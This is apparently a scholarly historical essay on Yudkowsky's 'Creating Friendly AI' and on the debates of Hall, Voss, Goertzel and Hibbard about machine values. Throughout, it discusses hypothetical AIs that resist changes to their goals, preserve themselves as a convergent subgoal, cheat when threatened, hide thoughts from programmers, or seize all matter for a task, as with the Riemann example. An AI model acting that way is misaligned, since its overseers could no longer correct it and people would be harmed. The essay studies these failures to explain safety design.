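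Others claimed that any rational superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure. Yudkowsky answered that pain and pleasure are only one way of providing feedback, which evolution found before any general intelligence existed to provide it. An AI that breaks a toe can work out that walking on it will worsen the damage and interfere with its plans. The AI that flashed its monitor at the thunder learned from failure without feeling anything. If an AI had an internal counter of success, it could foresee that tampering with the counter would leave its real goals unmet, so it would treat the prospect of limitless pleasure through a breakdown of its goal system as a danger.

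### What the argument leaves open about malice and kindness

Even without a self-centred goal system, a machine may act to protect itself, because it can usually achieve more of what it wants if it continues to exist. Survival is therefore a convergent subgoal, meaning one that serves many different supergoals. In Yudkowsky's account, the machine needs some capable agent with its goals to exist, but that agent could just as well be a newcomer from the star Aldebaran. A machine that could finish its task permanently would have no use for survival afterwards, and one whose supergoal was to shut itself down would have no use for it at all.

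Another convergent subgoal on Yudkowsky's list was turning human bodies into material for computing. A machine could do this without hating anyone, for instance to get more computing power for solving the Riemann hypothesis. The argument from evolution thus removes the fear that a superintelligence will come to hate or resent people, but not the danger that it will destroy them as a means to something else. Yudkowsky thought that films had taught people to worry "about exactly the wrong things", and he guaranteed that an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not first make a speech comparing people to the dinosaurs.

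Yudkowsky's argument applies to kindness as much as to malice, although he wrote far less about kindness. His fullest discussion of it concerns friendship. Cooperation with approximate equals is useful for almost any purpose, so an AI would have reasons to keep its promises whether it wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. It would have those reasons only while it needed other people or had something to fear from them. Human friends often stand by each other even when they no longer benefit, and Yudkowsky thought this loyalty was an adaptation too. People prefer allies who will not desert them, and they are fairly good at spotting those who will. An AI would have such loyalty only if its programmers provided it or if the AI had evolved under similar conditions.

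Some people proposed treating young AIs well so that they would treat humanity well in return. Yudkowsky saw no reason why lasting gratitude should be easier to build than unconditional Friendliness. He also thought relying on gratitude was riskier, because a grateful AI might decide that giving humanity 1% of the galaxy was enough to return the favor and keep the rest.

The argument that human motives would not appear by themselves undermines Yudkowsky's earlier reasoning. In 1998 he argued that machines would arrive at rational goals, citing intelligent people, himself included, who had replaced the goals evolution gave them. But those people also had a human capacity for sympathy and a human upbringing. In 2001 he described his altruism as a piece of "cognitive complexity" that he wanted to transfer into AIs. The transfer would hardly be necessary if intelligence produced altruism.

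### Motives that a machine might learn

So far the argument concerns motives that nothing has put into the machine. Learning can add things that no programmer wrote, and Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to learn a great deal. In one example, an AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. When a programmer tells it that curiosity does, the AI raises the probability to 99.9%, because it thinks the programmer would be very unlikely to say this if it were false.

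A belief that the programmers teach the AI can survive many failures. Suppose they tell it that curiosity succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts but is then very useful, and the AI is 98% sure they are right. After 1,694 failures in a row it would still be 90% sure, and it would take 6,086 to reduce that to 10%. To an observer, the AI would seem to explore for the sake of exploring. In Yudkowsky's design, however, it is curious only because it believes curiosity is useful, and it will stop whenever it expects curiosity to do harm.

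The design prevents learning from creating new supergoals. *Creating Friendly AI* contrasts it with a goal system in which value spreads by association. If such a system wanted a loud noise and noticed that lightning comes before thunder, it would come to value flashes as well. It would then keep flashing its monitor even though no noise followed, having learned something very like a new desire. The paper gives this as a reason to avoid associative goal systems, and claims that a causal system could do everything they can do equally well. The argument from evolution does not show that builders will follow this advice.

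Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1983, had already rewarded the wrong thing. It learned new rules of thumb and could alter its own contents, and Yudkowsky cited it as a case where a piece of the mind "cheats" by assigning value to itself. Protected source code, which Eurisko could not change, stopped this. Yudkowsky considered a ban on changing protected code sensible for any AI too unintelligent to foresee the effects of changing its goal system. But Eurisko had no evolved instincts, so the episode also shows that a learning program can acquire a bad priority without them.

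An AI could also acquire human motives by learning from people. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to read widely on the internet, where it would find many descriptions of people retaliating. A causal system would treat these as information about people, but a system that learned to behave by imitating what it read could pick up both the behaviour and whatever produces it. The effects of natural selection on humans would then have reached the machine indirectly. The AI might also learn kindness this way. He thought that even an untrained person who answered an AI's moral questions by instinct might teach it Friendliness, if the AI already had a good structure for learning. If the AI lacked strong initial ideas about what to absorb and what to ignore, he saw "several obvious ways" for the process to go wrong.

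### Motives from selection among AIs

Natural selection produced human motives, so the argument is least reassuring about AIs that someone creates through an evolutionary process. Yudkowsky did not intend to do this and thought it an inefficient way to build an AI, but he thought other people might try.

Yudkowsky first argued against the common assumption that an AI selected for skill at chess would acquire a will to live and a desire to reproduce. Suppose a programmer makes many copies of an AI, alters them at random, and keeps the ones that play best. Yudkowsky pointed out that nothing in this contest threatens the program's code except losing, whereas its pawns are always in danger, so the AI would develop an instinct for protecting pawns. Even if it started out wanting to win only in order to reproduce, generations of selection would reduce this to a plain urge to win at chess, because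 the extra reasoning doesn't improve its play.

The example supports his view that human motives need human conditions. In it, selection also replaces one supergoal with another that nobody chose. He thought such a contest might even produce a superintelligence if it had enormous computing power. He expected that the result would probably not be Friendly, but otherwise wrote, "I don't know what it would be."

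He was more hopeful about a contest that began with Friendly AIs. They would compete because they expected the contest to produce better Friendly AIs, so selfishness would give them no extra motivation or advantage. They could also check each other's mutations for damage to Friendliness, first with a tenth of their computing power and then with all of it. If the full check caught something the lighter one had missed, they should abandon the contest as unsafe. Even for AIs that reproduced freely and bought their own computers, he judged a slow slide into catastrophe to be "unlikely verging on the absurd", because they could inspect their own design and resist the effects of selection, which human ancestors could not do.

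This confidence depends on starting with AIs that are already Friendly and good at recognising when one of them is not. Without that starting point, or if the builders make AIs compete directly for survival, selection may well favour the self-centred goals it favoured in animals. Yudkowsky was especially worried about researchers who believed that all altruism is disguised selfishness, since they might evolve a purely selfish AI and think they had done it correctly. Such an AI would be selfish in the way a bacterium is, without the other instincts that limit human selfishness.

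Yudkowsky's main safeguard was to avoid using evolution, but he could not make other projects do the same. He noted that the method was popular with academics and that evolutionary projects might have ten times as much money and hardware as their rivals. With enough computing power, they might also overtake any project that took the time to make its AI Friendly. Humanity would then have to hope that every capable project took that time. He thought this might work with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

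## Creating Friendly AI (2001): misplaced goals and how a design might correct them

A machine with no human motives can still do terrible harm if it has the wrong goal, or if it pursues the right one carelessly. Yudkowsky illustrated this danger with what he called the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", material arranged for computing, and kills everyone in the process.

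A Friendly AI would work on a proof only because somebody had asked for it and the AI wanted to fulfil people's requests. Killing that person would defeat the purpose of the subgoal, because nobody would be left to receive the proof. Yudkowsky compared the mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks.

### Two routes to the catastrophe

An AI with good supergoals could still cause a catastrophe if it spent too little computing power on predicting the consequences of its plan, or knew too little about people to see why they would mind. Yudkowsky suggested simple warning signs. For example, the AI could estimate how many grams of matter a plan would affect, and think much harder about the plan if the estimate was large.

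He also expected more intelligent AIs to make this kind of mistake less often. An AI that can rebuild the solar system should be able to notice that doing so would kill people, and that killing them is not Friendly. Programmers would also see a serious fault cause many harmless accidents in the laboratory before it caused a disaster.

This is reasonable, but it assumes that an AI's foresight grows as fast as its power to act, and that programmers recognise the small accidents as signs of a larger problem. It also assumes that the AI has the right supergoal, since better foresight would only make an AI with the wrong one more effective at achieving something nobody wants.

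The catastrophe could also happen because the builders made solving the Riemann hypothesis the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. This AI makes no mistake by its own standards. It may know that people want to live, but its goals give that fact no weight. Yudkowsky thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" and "total uncaring recklessness" could lead anyone to build it. People who want a proof want it for some further reason, and not badly enough to kill six billion people. If they tell the machine only to find a proof, they leave out everything that limits their own desire for one.

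Yudkowsky thought no one was stupid enough to make the extreme version of this error, but he took subtler versions more seriously. People who worried about controlling AIs often proposed taking something they valued as a means and making it a supergoal for the machine, hoping that an absolute goal would leave no loopholes. Yudkowsky replied that this would not help the AI understand what they meant, and that it would remove the context that made the goal sensible.

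One of his imaginary dialogues makes the mistake look even easier to make. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to transform the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests that this isn't what he meant by "love". The AI answers "So what?" and carries on, because it sees that revising its goal would lead to fewer copies. The programmer has failed to put what he meant into words, but he isn't reckless about human life.

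### Where the example came from

In his glossary, Yudkowsky wrote that, as he recalled, he first heard this version of the Riemann example, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credits Minsky without qualification and describes an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis that might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Alignment Forum's *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, and it follows Yudkowsky's glossary so closely that it adds no independent evidence.

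The example was therefore in writing by June 2001, and Yudkowsky remembered Minsky as his source. It is less clear when Minsky first used it and how much of the detail was his. The version that Wikipedia attributes to Minsky involves the Earth and supercomputers, whereas Yudkowsky's involves the whole solar system and the extinction of humanity. Bostrom used a similar example in 2002.

The general idea is older, and Yudkowsky cited James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) for a variant in which the danger emerges from pressures inside the system. He also treated the catastrophe as a form of the "Devil's Contract", in which someone gets exactly what they asked for and regrets it. He distinguished "diabolic" versions, in which the other party twists the request, from "golemic" ones, in which it follows the words mechanically. The AI whose only goal is a proof is golemic, since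 it isn't trying to cheat anyone.

### Subgoals that many goals share

The proof-seeking AI takes over the solar system because matter and computing power would help it find a proof. They would also help with many other goals, so acquiring them is a convergent subgoal. Yudkowsky thought such subgoals would "pop up even if not designed". The idea later became known as instrumental convergence, and the Riemann catastrophe is now a standard illustration of it.

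His most obvious example was the wish to become more effective. Like survival, it is useful only while the AI's goals need further work.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky considered what an AI would do after finishing a task that nothing could ever undo. All its options would then be worth zero, so it might become inactive, continue with a leftover subgoal it had failed to cancel, or choose actions at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". If the AI made random changes to its own code in this state, he expected it to destroy itself before long.

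Yudkowsky listed self-enhancement, curiosity and a counterpart to the human sense of beauty as convergent subgoals that are useful to builders.

*Creating Friendly AI* lists converting human bodies into computronium among the subgoals an AI should avoid. Using up the last of the solar system might bring only a tiny gain, but that is enough if the AI's goals give no value to the way things are now. An AI seeking a proof could therefore kill people even if its goals gave the proof little value, as long as they gave no value to leaving people alone.

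Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI". A subgoal that serves most supergoals gets no extra weight from that fact in an AI whose own supergoals count against it. An AI that values human lives will count killing people as bad, however useful their atoms may be. He saw convergence mainly as a reason to make sure that the first superintelligence was Friendly, because it let him predict roughly what an unfriendly one would do.

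### Keeping one's goals as a danger

Yudkowsky also listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the convergent subgoals to avoid. An AI with this subgoal would protect a mistaken supergoal just as it would a good one. He considered programmer error nearly certain, so he did not want a machine that would defend its first goals forever.

*Creating Friendly AI* uses a simple example to show how an AI could come to resist changes to its goals. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and the programmers want to remove the third. Its future self will pursue all three if it stops them, but only two if it doesn't. The AI judges both futures by its present three supergoals, so it prefers the first and resists the change.

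Threats don't reliably correct misplaced goals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants only growth, whose makers threaten to destroy it unless it changes its goals. Complying may then be rational, but he noted that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that programmers could lock an AI's behaviour in place. He argued that if they write code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green whatever its camera shows, the AI will believe it only until it can examine its own beliefs and rewrite its own code. It will then find the anomaly and remove it. Similarly, if someone replaces its fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, it will restore the fast one, or reinvent it if the original has been deleted. He concluded that a feature survives repeated self-improvement only if the AI sees a reason to have it. Programmers who rely on inhibitions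 will need more inhibitions to protect the first ones, and will find each increase in the AI's intelligence a threat.

A Friendly AI therefore has to want its makers to correct it. Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. "Content" means getting particular decisions right, such as whether to obey a request that would hurt a third person. "Acquisition" means building an AI that can learn what is Friendly, and "structure" means building one that wants to learn it.

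For content, Yudkowsky provisionally used what he called volition-based Friendliness, in which the AI should fulfil people's requests and prevent pain, death and other changes that they don't consent to. He thought content mattered least, because an AI that can and wants to learn will repair mistakes in it. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest of the three in absolute terms, but that anyone who built an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would have to solve most of it anyway.

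A typical goal system can correct its subgoals as it learns more about the world, and a seed AI can also correct its code. Yudkowsky wanted a system that could also correct its supergoals and even the philosophy behind them. If this worked perfectly, different teams would end up with the same AI whatever mistakes they made, and the only decision left to them would be whether to build a Friendly one.

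### Goals as hypotheses

The first part of his design was external reference semantics. The AI treats its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, called Friendliness, rather than as true by definition. An astronomer whose estimate of a star's distance turns out to be wrong has no reason to defend it, because the aim was to find the real distance. An AI that wants to do what is really Friendly can likewise welcome a correction to its description of Friendliness.

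Yudkowsky compared two simple ways an AI could represent its goal with a third, more complex one. In the first, the AI aims at whatever its memory currently stores under the name "Friendliness", so it could succeed by replacing the entry with something easier. In the second, it aims at a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. The AI then gains nothing by replacing the entry, but it will defend the description even if its programmers got it wrong. In the third, the AI aims at what the description is meant to capture, which avoids both faults.

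The programmers' statements serve as evidence. In his worked example, the AI is 90% sure that some action, X, is Friendly. Of 100,000 possible worlds, X is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmers' reactions divide up as follows:

| | X is Friendly | X is not Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers call X Friendly | 72,000 | 100 |
| Programmers call X unFriendly | 9 | 9,000 |
| Programmers say nothing | 17,991 | 900 |

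If the programmers call X unFriendly, only 9,009 worlds remain, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. The AI, which had thought X was probably fine, is now 99.9% sure that it is not. If the programmers say nothing, the AI's confidence that X is fine rises slightly, to about 95%, because they are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones.

Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep the programmers available. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually affects all plans equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But it counts against a plan that would cut the AI off from further information, because the AI would lose the chance to find out what its description had missed.

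Attaching a probability to each supergoal is not enough, because if certain events simply raise or lower the probabilities, the AI may try to bring about those events. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a second version of the dialogue about loving mommy and daddy, in which the AI concludes that its real supergoal is to make the programmer satisfied with its goals. It offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction, and when he objects, it assures him that he will soon be satisfied with this plan too.

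### Learning where the programmers' values come from

An AI that learns from its programmers will eventually ask how they know what is Friendly. The second part of the design, shaper/anchor semantics, is meant to let it find out. A shaper is anything that helps produce a person's moral conclusions. It may be a principle, such as the equality of all people, or a habit of thought, such as expecting a reason for treating people differently.

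Yudkowsky imagined someone who wants the AI to give half weight to the requests of people whose surnames end in "p". Most people would reject this at once because they see no reason for it. The advocate might then claim that these people are responsible for 90% of all mime performances and deserve it. This is a bad argument, but it shows that even the advocate feels the need to cite a relevant difference.

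Suppose a programmer believed the claim about mimes and taught the AI to discriminate against them. If the AI had learned only the rule, it would have no way to correct it. If it also knew how the programmer arrived at the rule, it could check the claim, find it false, and drop the rule. It would keep his sound principle that unequal treatment needs a reason, and could apply it to cases he never considered.

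Anchors are for judgements that people can't fully explain. A programmer may feel sure that an action is wrong, give a poor argument against it, and suspect there are better reasons. If the programmer marks the judgement as an anchor, the AI will not discard it when the argument fails. It will consider that there may be a good unstated reason, and look for it in whatever was going on in the programmer's mind. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to attach anchors to everything that made them nervous, since the AI would correctly treat the anchors as evidence of nervousness.

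Yudkowsky did not want the result to depend on which programmers the AI happened to study. He thought the AI should trace their philosophies back to the mental equipment that nearly all humans share, and leave out what was peculiar to each person. He expected that when the AI combined everybody's desires, the selfish ones would largely cancel out, because each person's selfish desires favour someone different, while the altruistic ones would reinforce each other.

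Yudkowsky used the example of two children and a candy bar to explain fairness. One child wants all of it and the other wants to split it equally. Giving the first child three-quarters would be a compromise between their demands, but it wouldn't be fair. He thought that if 95% of humanity recognised an equal split as fair, the remaining 5% who each wanted the whole solar system should not affect the outcome.

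This rests on a guess about human psychology for which he offered little evidence. People may share their basic mental equipment and still reach different moral conclusions after long reflection. He also set an easier minimum standard, requiring the AI's conclusions to converge at least as well as people's existing intuitions do. He thought at least 95% of people would probably agree that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unFriendly.

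### Correcting the design itself

The third part, causal validity semantics, extends correction to the AI's whole architecture. The AI regards itself as the product of a causal chain that began with its makers' intentions, and tries to undo whatever went wrong along the way. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is typing the word "friendly" when a stray "q" appears after the "r". Unless it has a reason to think "frqendly" is better, it deletes the "q" and types the "i" it had planned.

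*Creating Friendly AI* treats a badly designed goal system as the same kind of error as a bug, a typo or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. If the programmers come to regret even causal validity semantics, they should be able to tell the AI that this design was a mistake, and the AI should then rewrite itself the way they should have written it.

*Creating Friendly AI* bases the correction of misplaced goals on a "rule of derivative validity", which holds that effects "cannot have greater validity than their causes". An AI that finds a new goal in its memory should ask how the goal got there. If a stray particle caused it, the AI has no reason to adopt it. The question is harder for an AI that suspects its programmers were wrong about everything, because its idea of having a purpose also came from their thinking. If it wants to get its morality from another source, it has to explain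 what that source is.

Yudkowsky returned to the AI that wanted to fill the universe with copies of its programmer. With causal validity semantics, the AI accepts that the programmer misspoke and agrees to revise its goals, but this does little good because it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. In the last version, it has also learned from practice that it sometimes misunderstands instructions. It reasons that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks before acting, which gives the programmer time to correct it.

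### Whether the scheme escapes the problem

The scheme lets programmers recover from a bad supergoal, but only if the AI already wants to be corrected, and someone has to design that desire into it. An AI whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis may understand all three parts of the scheme and have no reason to use them. It will see that its programmers intended something else, but their intentions will matter to it only if they help or hinder the proof.

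Yudkowsky recognised a version of this circularity in a young AI's trust in its programmers. It trusts their statements because it believes they are reliable, and it believes this because they told it so. He called the circularity irreducible but not fatal, since the belief may still be true. However, if the AI reads about human nature and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers have greatly overstated their confidence, their statements alone cannot raise its trust above 99.8%. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something fundamental, it may have to doubt almost everything they taught it, including its methods for detecting lies.

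An AI that accepts correction because it is uncertain has less reason to do so as it grows more confident. Suppose it has to choose between two actions, and a mistake either way would be equally bad. It is 95% sure that the first is right, and thinks its programmers are right 90% of the time. If they tell it to choose the second, its confidence in the first drops to about 68%, so it still chooses the first. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, but if a design fault has made it overconfident, the programmers may be unable to correct it by telling it so.

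Yudkowsky wanted the AI to become independent eventually, and thought that the programmers' moral views should then count no more than anyone else's. For its early years he proposed extra rules called ethical injunctions, such as never trying to hide its thoughts or actions from its programmers. This rule had no exceptions, because a young AI that believed it had a good reason to break it was more likely to be malfunctioning than to be right. But he admitted that an AI whose goals had gone badly wrong might not care about its injunctions. Their main use was to let a Friendly AI and its programmers guard together against what the AI might become.

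An objective morality could free designers from having to give an AI the right starting point. Yudkowsky wrote that people want "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", one that would persuade even a mind with no desires. With such an argument, programmers could delete an AI's entire philosophy and the AI would rebuild it from the facts. Without one, he conceded, Friendliness was unstable in the sense that an AI would not rebuild it after such a deletion. He hoped that an AI that lost all its values would shut down in an orderly way because its programmers had prepared it to.

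By 2001 Yudkowsky thought that his earlier reliance on objective morality had taken the rule of derivative validity too far. If every value needs a valid cause, and the universe began with none, then nothing has value, including following the rule. He admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

He therefore based Friendliness on what he called renormalization, in which the AI uses its values as a whole to judge each part of them, along with the history that produced them. A value supported only by itself should stand out and disappear. Human philosophers similarly try to improve their views, starting from the values they already have. He would take an objective morality "if I can get it", but the design did not rely on one.

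This process can remove isolated mistakes, but it has no obvious way to detect a fault shared by most of the values used to judge them. Yudkowsky accepted that some correct content had to be there at the start. The builders' task is still easier than writing a perfect list of goals, because they can rely on the AI to correct many of the details. But they must correctly design the AI's desire to make those corrections and its standard for what counts as an improvement. The AI's goals can change, but its design still determines what they become.

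### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with causal validity semantics and enough Friendly content could handle any moral problem a human could. But he called this "still very tentative" and wrote that he would not be the least bit surprised if it needed correction. In 2004 he gave a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, which he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

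In 2001, Yudkowsky no longer relied on finding an argument that could persuade every possible mind of what is right, but he still regarded the lack of one as a kind of instability. In 2008 he rejected the idea that what is right must be able to persuade every mind. By that standard, it is no objection to an AI's values that some minds would reject them. The builders still have to give the AI the right starting point, and no argument will supply it if they fail.

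## Contemporaries who expected machines to learn or discover their values

Yudkowsky wanted builders to design both an AI's wish to be corrected and its standard for what counts as a correction. Several of his contemporaries thought a machine could get its values more naturally, by learning them from people or by seeing what morality is good for. Not all of them accepted the benevolence inference, and most agreed with Yudkowsky that a badly built machine would be dangerous. They disagreed with him mainly about what builders should put into the machine.

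### Hall on machines with consciences

J. Storrs Hall's *Ethics for Machines* (2000), published a year before *Creating Friendly AI*, argued that if people could build machines morally better than themselves, they had a duty to. The Foresight Institute's notice *"Ethics for Machines" Paper* reported that the institute's chairman, Drexler, strongly recommended it. Drexler also praised Yudkowsky's book.

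Hall compared morality to language. Children are born ready to learn grammar, and they pick up whichever language they hear. He thought they had a similar instinct for learning a moral code, and that the codes themselves evolve. Historically, he wrote, "the codes are smarter than the people are". In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two people does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet if both cheat, both end up worse off than if neither had. A group whose rules happen to forbid cheating will tend to prosper, and other groups will imitate it, even if nobody in the group can explain what the rules are for.

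On this account there is no absolute right and wrong, just as evolution produces no perfect animal, but some moral codes make a society more dynamic than others. Hall expected similar pressures to act on machines. If people left AIs to evolve consciences on their own, most AI societies would die off because they wasted too much time fighting, and those that stumbled on sound moral behaviour would eventually prosper. "Personally I don't want to wait," he wrote. He wanted researchers to understand the human moral sense in enough technical detail to build something like it into machines.

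Hall advised against simply programming the machines to treat people as a special case, because machines smarter than their makers would find the loopholes or reprogram themselves. He thought they would be more likely to keep an ethics that was useful to them too. He pointed out that they would probably want to create smarter robots of their own, which would put them in the position people are in now.

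Hall argued that morally superior machines would be good by adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it. In Hall's version, the choice is between an entirely human world and one that also contains wise and sensitive robots, superior to humans in every way. Hall thought the second looked better, since the chooser might turn out to be one of the robots and, if not, would benefit from their help. The only drawback Hall saw was that the humans might be envious.

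Hall offered a reason for a machine to keep its morals without relying on moral truths that would motivate every mind. The reason is strongest among machines of similar power, which gain from each other's good behaviour. Hall noted that the pressure to include more beings in a moral code weakens when those beings compete for resources, and an AI that wants all the matter in the solar system competes with everyone. An AI that builds smarter successors could also protect itself by giving them its own goals, without adopting any rule that protects people. In the thought experiment, Hall assumed that the robots would want to help.

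Hall accepted that goals come from design, at least for the first machines. He considered the fear of powerful machines without consciences fully justified and called building "superhuman sociopaths" blatantly stupid, so he clearly thought that a machine could be both brilliant and amoral. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected selection to favour morality in the long run, however the first machines turned out. He later moved closer to the benevolence inference, suggesting in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, that people had become better because they had become smarter and that AIs would do the same.

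### Morality as something to reason out

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur and AI researcher, criticised Hall in an essay, *Ethics for Transhumans*. *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* summarises his objections. One was that Hall had confused description with prescription. If certain rules made societies prosper, that helps explain why people hold them, but it does not show that anyone ought to follow them. Voss also complained that Hall had neither clearly defined nor justified the "group dynamism" by which he judged moral codes. This complaint is fair, because Hall counted military power among the signs of a successful code, and a ruthless society can be militarily powerful.

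Voss believed that people could derive a morality rationally, and he thought Hall had missed how much morality depends on high-level intelligence and consciousness. He also objected to Hall treating self-interest and common sense as forces that morality has to overcome. Of the writers discussed here, apart from the later Hall, he gives the most support to the premise that a smarter mind knows better what is right. In the summary he neither accepted nor rejected the claim that a machine's goals come from its design. Even if reason can derive a morality, a machine that derived it might not care about it. If Voss meant that morality serves an agent's own interests, design still matters, because a machine's interests depend on what somebody built it to want.

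A few subscribers to SL4 went further and defended an objective morality. In *Geddes's final hurrah*, posted on 5 August 2005, Marc Geddes set out to prove one before leaving the list. He argued that laws must determine how thought relates to the brain, or to whatever else does the thinking, and that these laws must be the same for all sentient beings. He concluded that thinking has an objective core that is more fundamental than what anyone happens to want.

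If Geddes was right that this core includes morality, a superintelligence could find at least some moral truths regardless of who built it, and he would be rejecting the claim that its values depend on its design. But minds can obey the same laws of thought and still want different things, as Yudkowsky's two machines do with their opposite wishes for a sponge. Deriving a morality from the laws of thought also requires showing that those laws determine what a mind wants.

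### Goertzel on goals that drift

Goertzel, whose praise Yudkowsky had printed at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, was working on his own AI system, Novamente. Yudkowsky asked him to describe its goal system. On 8 March 2002 he sent SL4 *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel 2002), a rough draft he had just typed for a book about the system.

Novamente's goals were nodes in a large network and did not form a strict hierarchy. Goertzel thought its designers could still produce much the same effect as Yudkowsky's design by constantly feeding activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to form links that made its other goals subgoals of this one.

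Goertzel doubted that an AI would stay Friendly as it repeatedly rewrote itself. If it made a small error in a rewrite meant to keep it Friendly, it could become slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, and it would then plan the next rewrite with that poorer judgement. As a rough illustration, if each rewrite preserved 99% of the judgement's accuracy, about 37% would remain after a hundred rewrites. Goertzel thought such an error was almost inevitable, and that the AI's idea of Friendliness might drift even without one.

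Goertzel thought it would probably be impossible to give the AI a further goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change, because a concept gets its meaning from its relations to all the other concepts in the mind. If an AI's ideas of harm and of persons change, the same rule against harming persons will lead it to act differently.

The objection is strong against a machine that aims at whatever its current description of Friendliness specifies. Yudkowsky had designed his AI to treat the description as a hypothesis and to accept evidence against it, so errors need not accumulate as they do in the calculation above. But Goertzel's argument also applies to the concepts the AI would need to recognise a correction, such as an idea of who its programmers are and what they meant.

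He tentatively suggested keeping the AI in human company. People who deal with each other constantly tend to keep the same definitions of things, which he saw as a large part of culture. An AI that belonged to a community of Friendly humans would be more likely to keep a human idea of Friendliness, though he added that this was "not a demonstrable panacea". It would presumably work least well for the kind of AI that worried Yudkowsky most, one that rewrites itself many times within hours.

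In his essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, written two months later, Goertzel (2002) also disputed what should be at the top of the hierarchy. He distinguished basic values from the specific moral rules people derive from them. Nearly everyone values human life, for example, but people still disagree bitterly about abortion and capital punishment. He believed that minds naturally form what he called a dual network, in which more abstract ideas control the more concrete ones below them. He thought friendliness to humans was too concrete for the top and unnatural for a radically nonhuman mind to put first. He predicted that an AI would overturn a hierarchy with friendliness at the top once it began to modify itself seriously.

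Goertzel therefore wanted to start with very general values, which the builders would instil partly by programming and partly by teaching through experience. He did not think programming alone would be enough, because an intelligent system constantly reorganises itself and might delete a moral rule or reinterpret the words in it.

People could lose their special protection under his scheme, because a value general enough to survive every rewrite may be too general to keep anyone in particular alive. He gave the example of an AI whose basic value is "value life". For that AI, valuing human life might be a derived rule with about the same standing as valuing cows has in human culture. Earlier in the essay, he had hoped that the Earth would not fill up with AIs that feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep.

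In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* (6 May 2002), Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel had confused the structure of categories, which runs from abstract to concrete, with that of goals, which runs from ends to means. An end need not be more abstract than the means to it. He thought most goals concern things at a middle level of abstraction, such as chairs, which are easier to picture than furniture in general. An AI might come to see Friendliness at this level too. Even if it did not, he thought an abstract goal would not be very hard to keep stable if the AI had concrete examples and some feedback, perhaps just a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

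Yudkowsky answered the point about abstraction better than the point about drift, since a goal can be easy to picture and still change its meaning. Neither man had a system to test his view on. Goertzel admitted that nobody had the science to estimate how likely the failures were, but he guessed that they were extremely likely and supposed that Yudkowsky thought the opposite.

They agreed about where values come from. Goertzel thought it would be "bizarre and foolish" to expect AIs to arrive at a moral code similar to ours by themselves, since human cultures have very different moral codes despite sharing the same biology. He accepted that an AI's values depend on how people make it, but he counted its upbringing and later company as part of how it is made.

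### Hibbard's proposal to reward human happiness

In February 2001, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin made a more definite proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard 2001). He proposed giving machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, instead of laws of behaviour such as Asimov's. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer would.

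The builders would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones, as the values that guide their learning. These values would reinforce behaviour that made people happy and discourage behaviour that made them unhappy. The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

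Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that simply maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. He therefore wanted it to care about each person as a mother cares about each of her children. He also wanted it to have no values in its own interest, because people would not understand its thoughts well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs.

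Hibbard accepted that goals come from design. In December 2002 he told Yudkowsky on SL4 that the key to human safety was to control the values that reinforce a machine's learning. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he wrote that people have to accept the competitive motives evolution gave them but can design the motives of machines.

Hibbard (2003) objected to Yudkowsky's method and politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, dated 9 May 2003, he argued that rich companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them values such as profit and military power. He said the Singularity Institute's guidelines would not prevent this, because they let the programmers or the AI decide what words like "good" and "mistaken" meant. Yudkowsky's full definition of Friendliness also required the AI to understand most of humanity, which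 only a superintelligence could do. Hibbard asked which values would guide the AI's learning until then. He called for a public movement and government regulation.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that the theory still needed an account of how to teach the AI. He was much less worried about greed than about accidents. He thought that people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", because the AI would not do what they believed they had told it.

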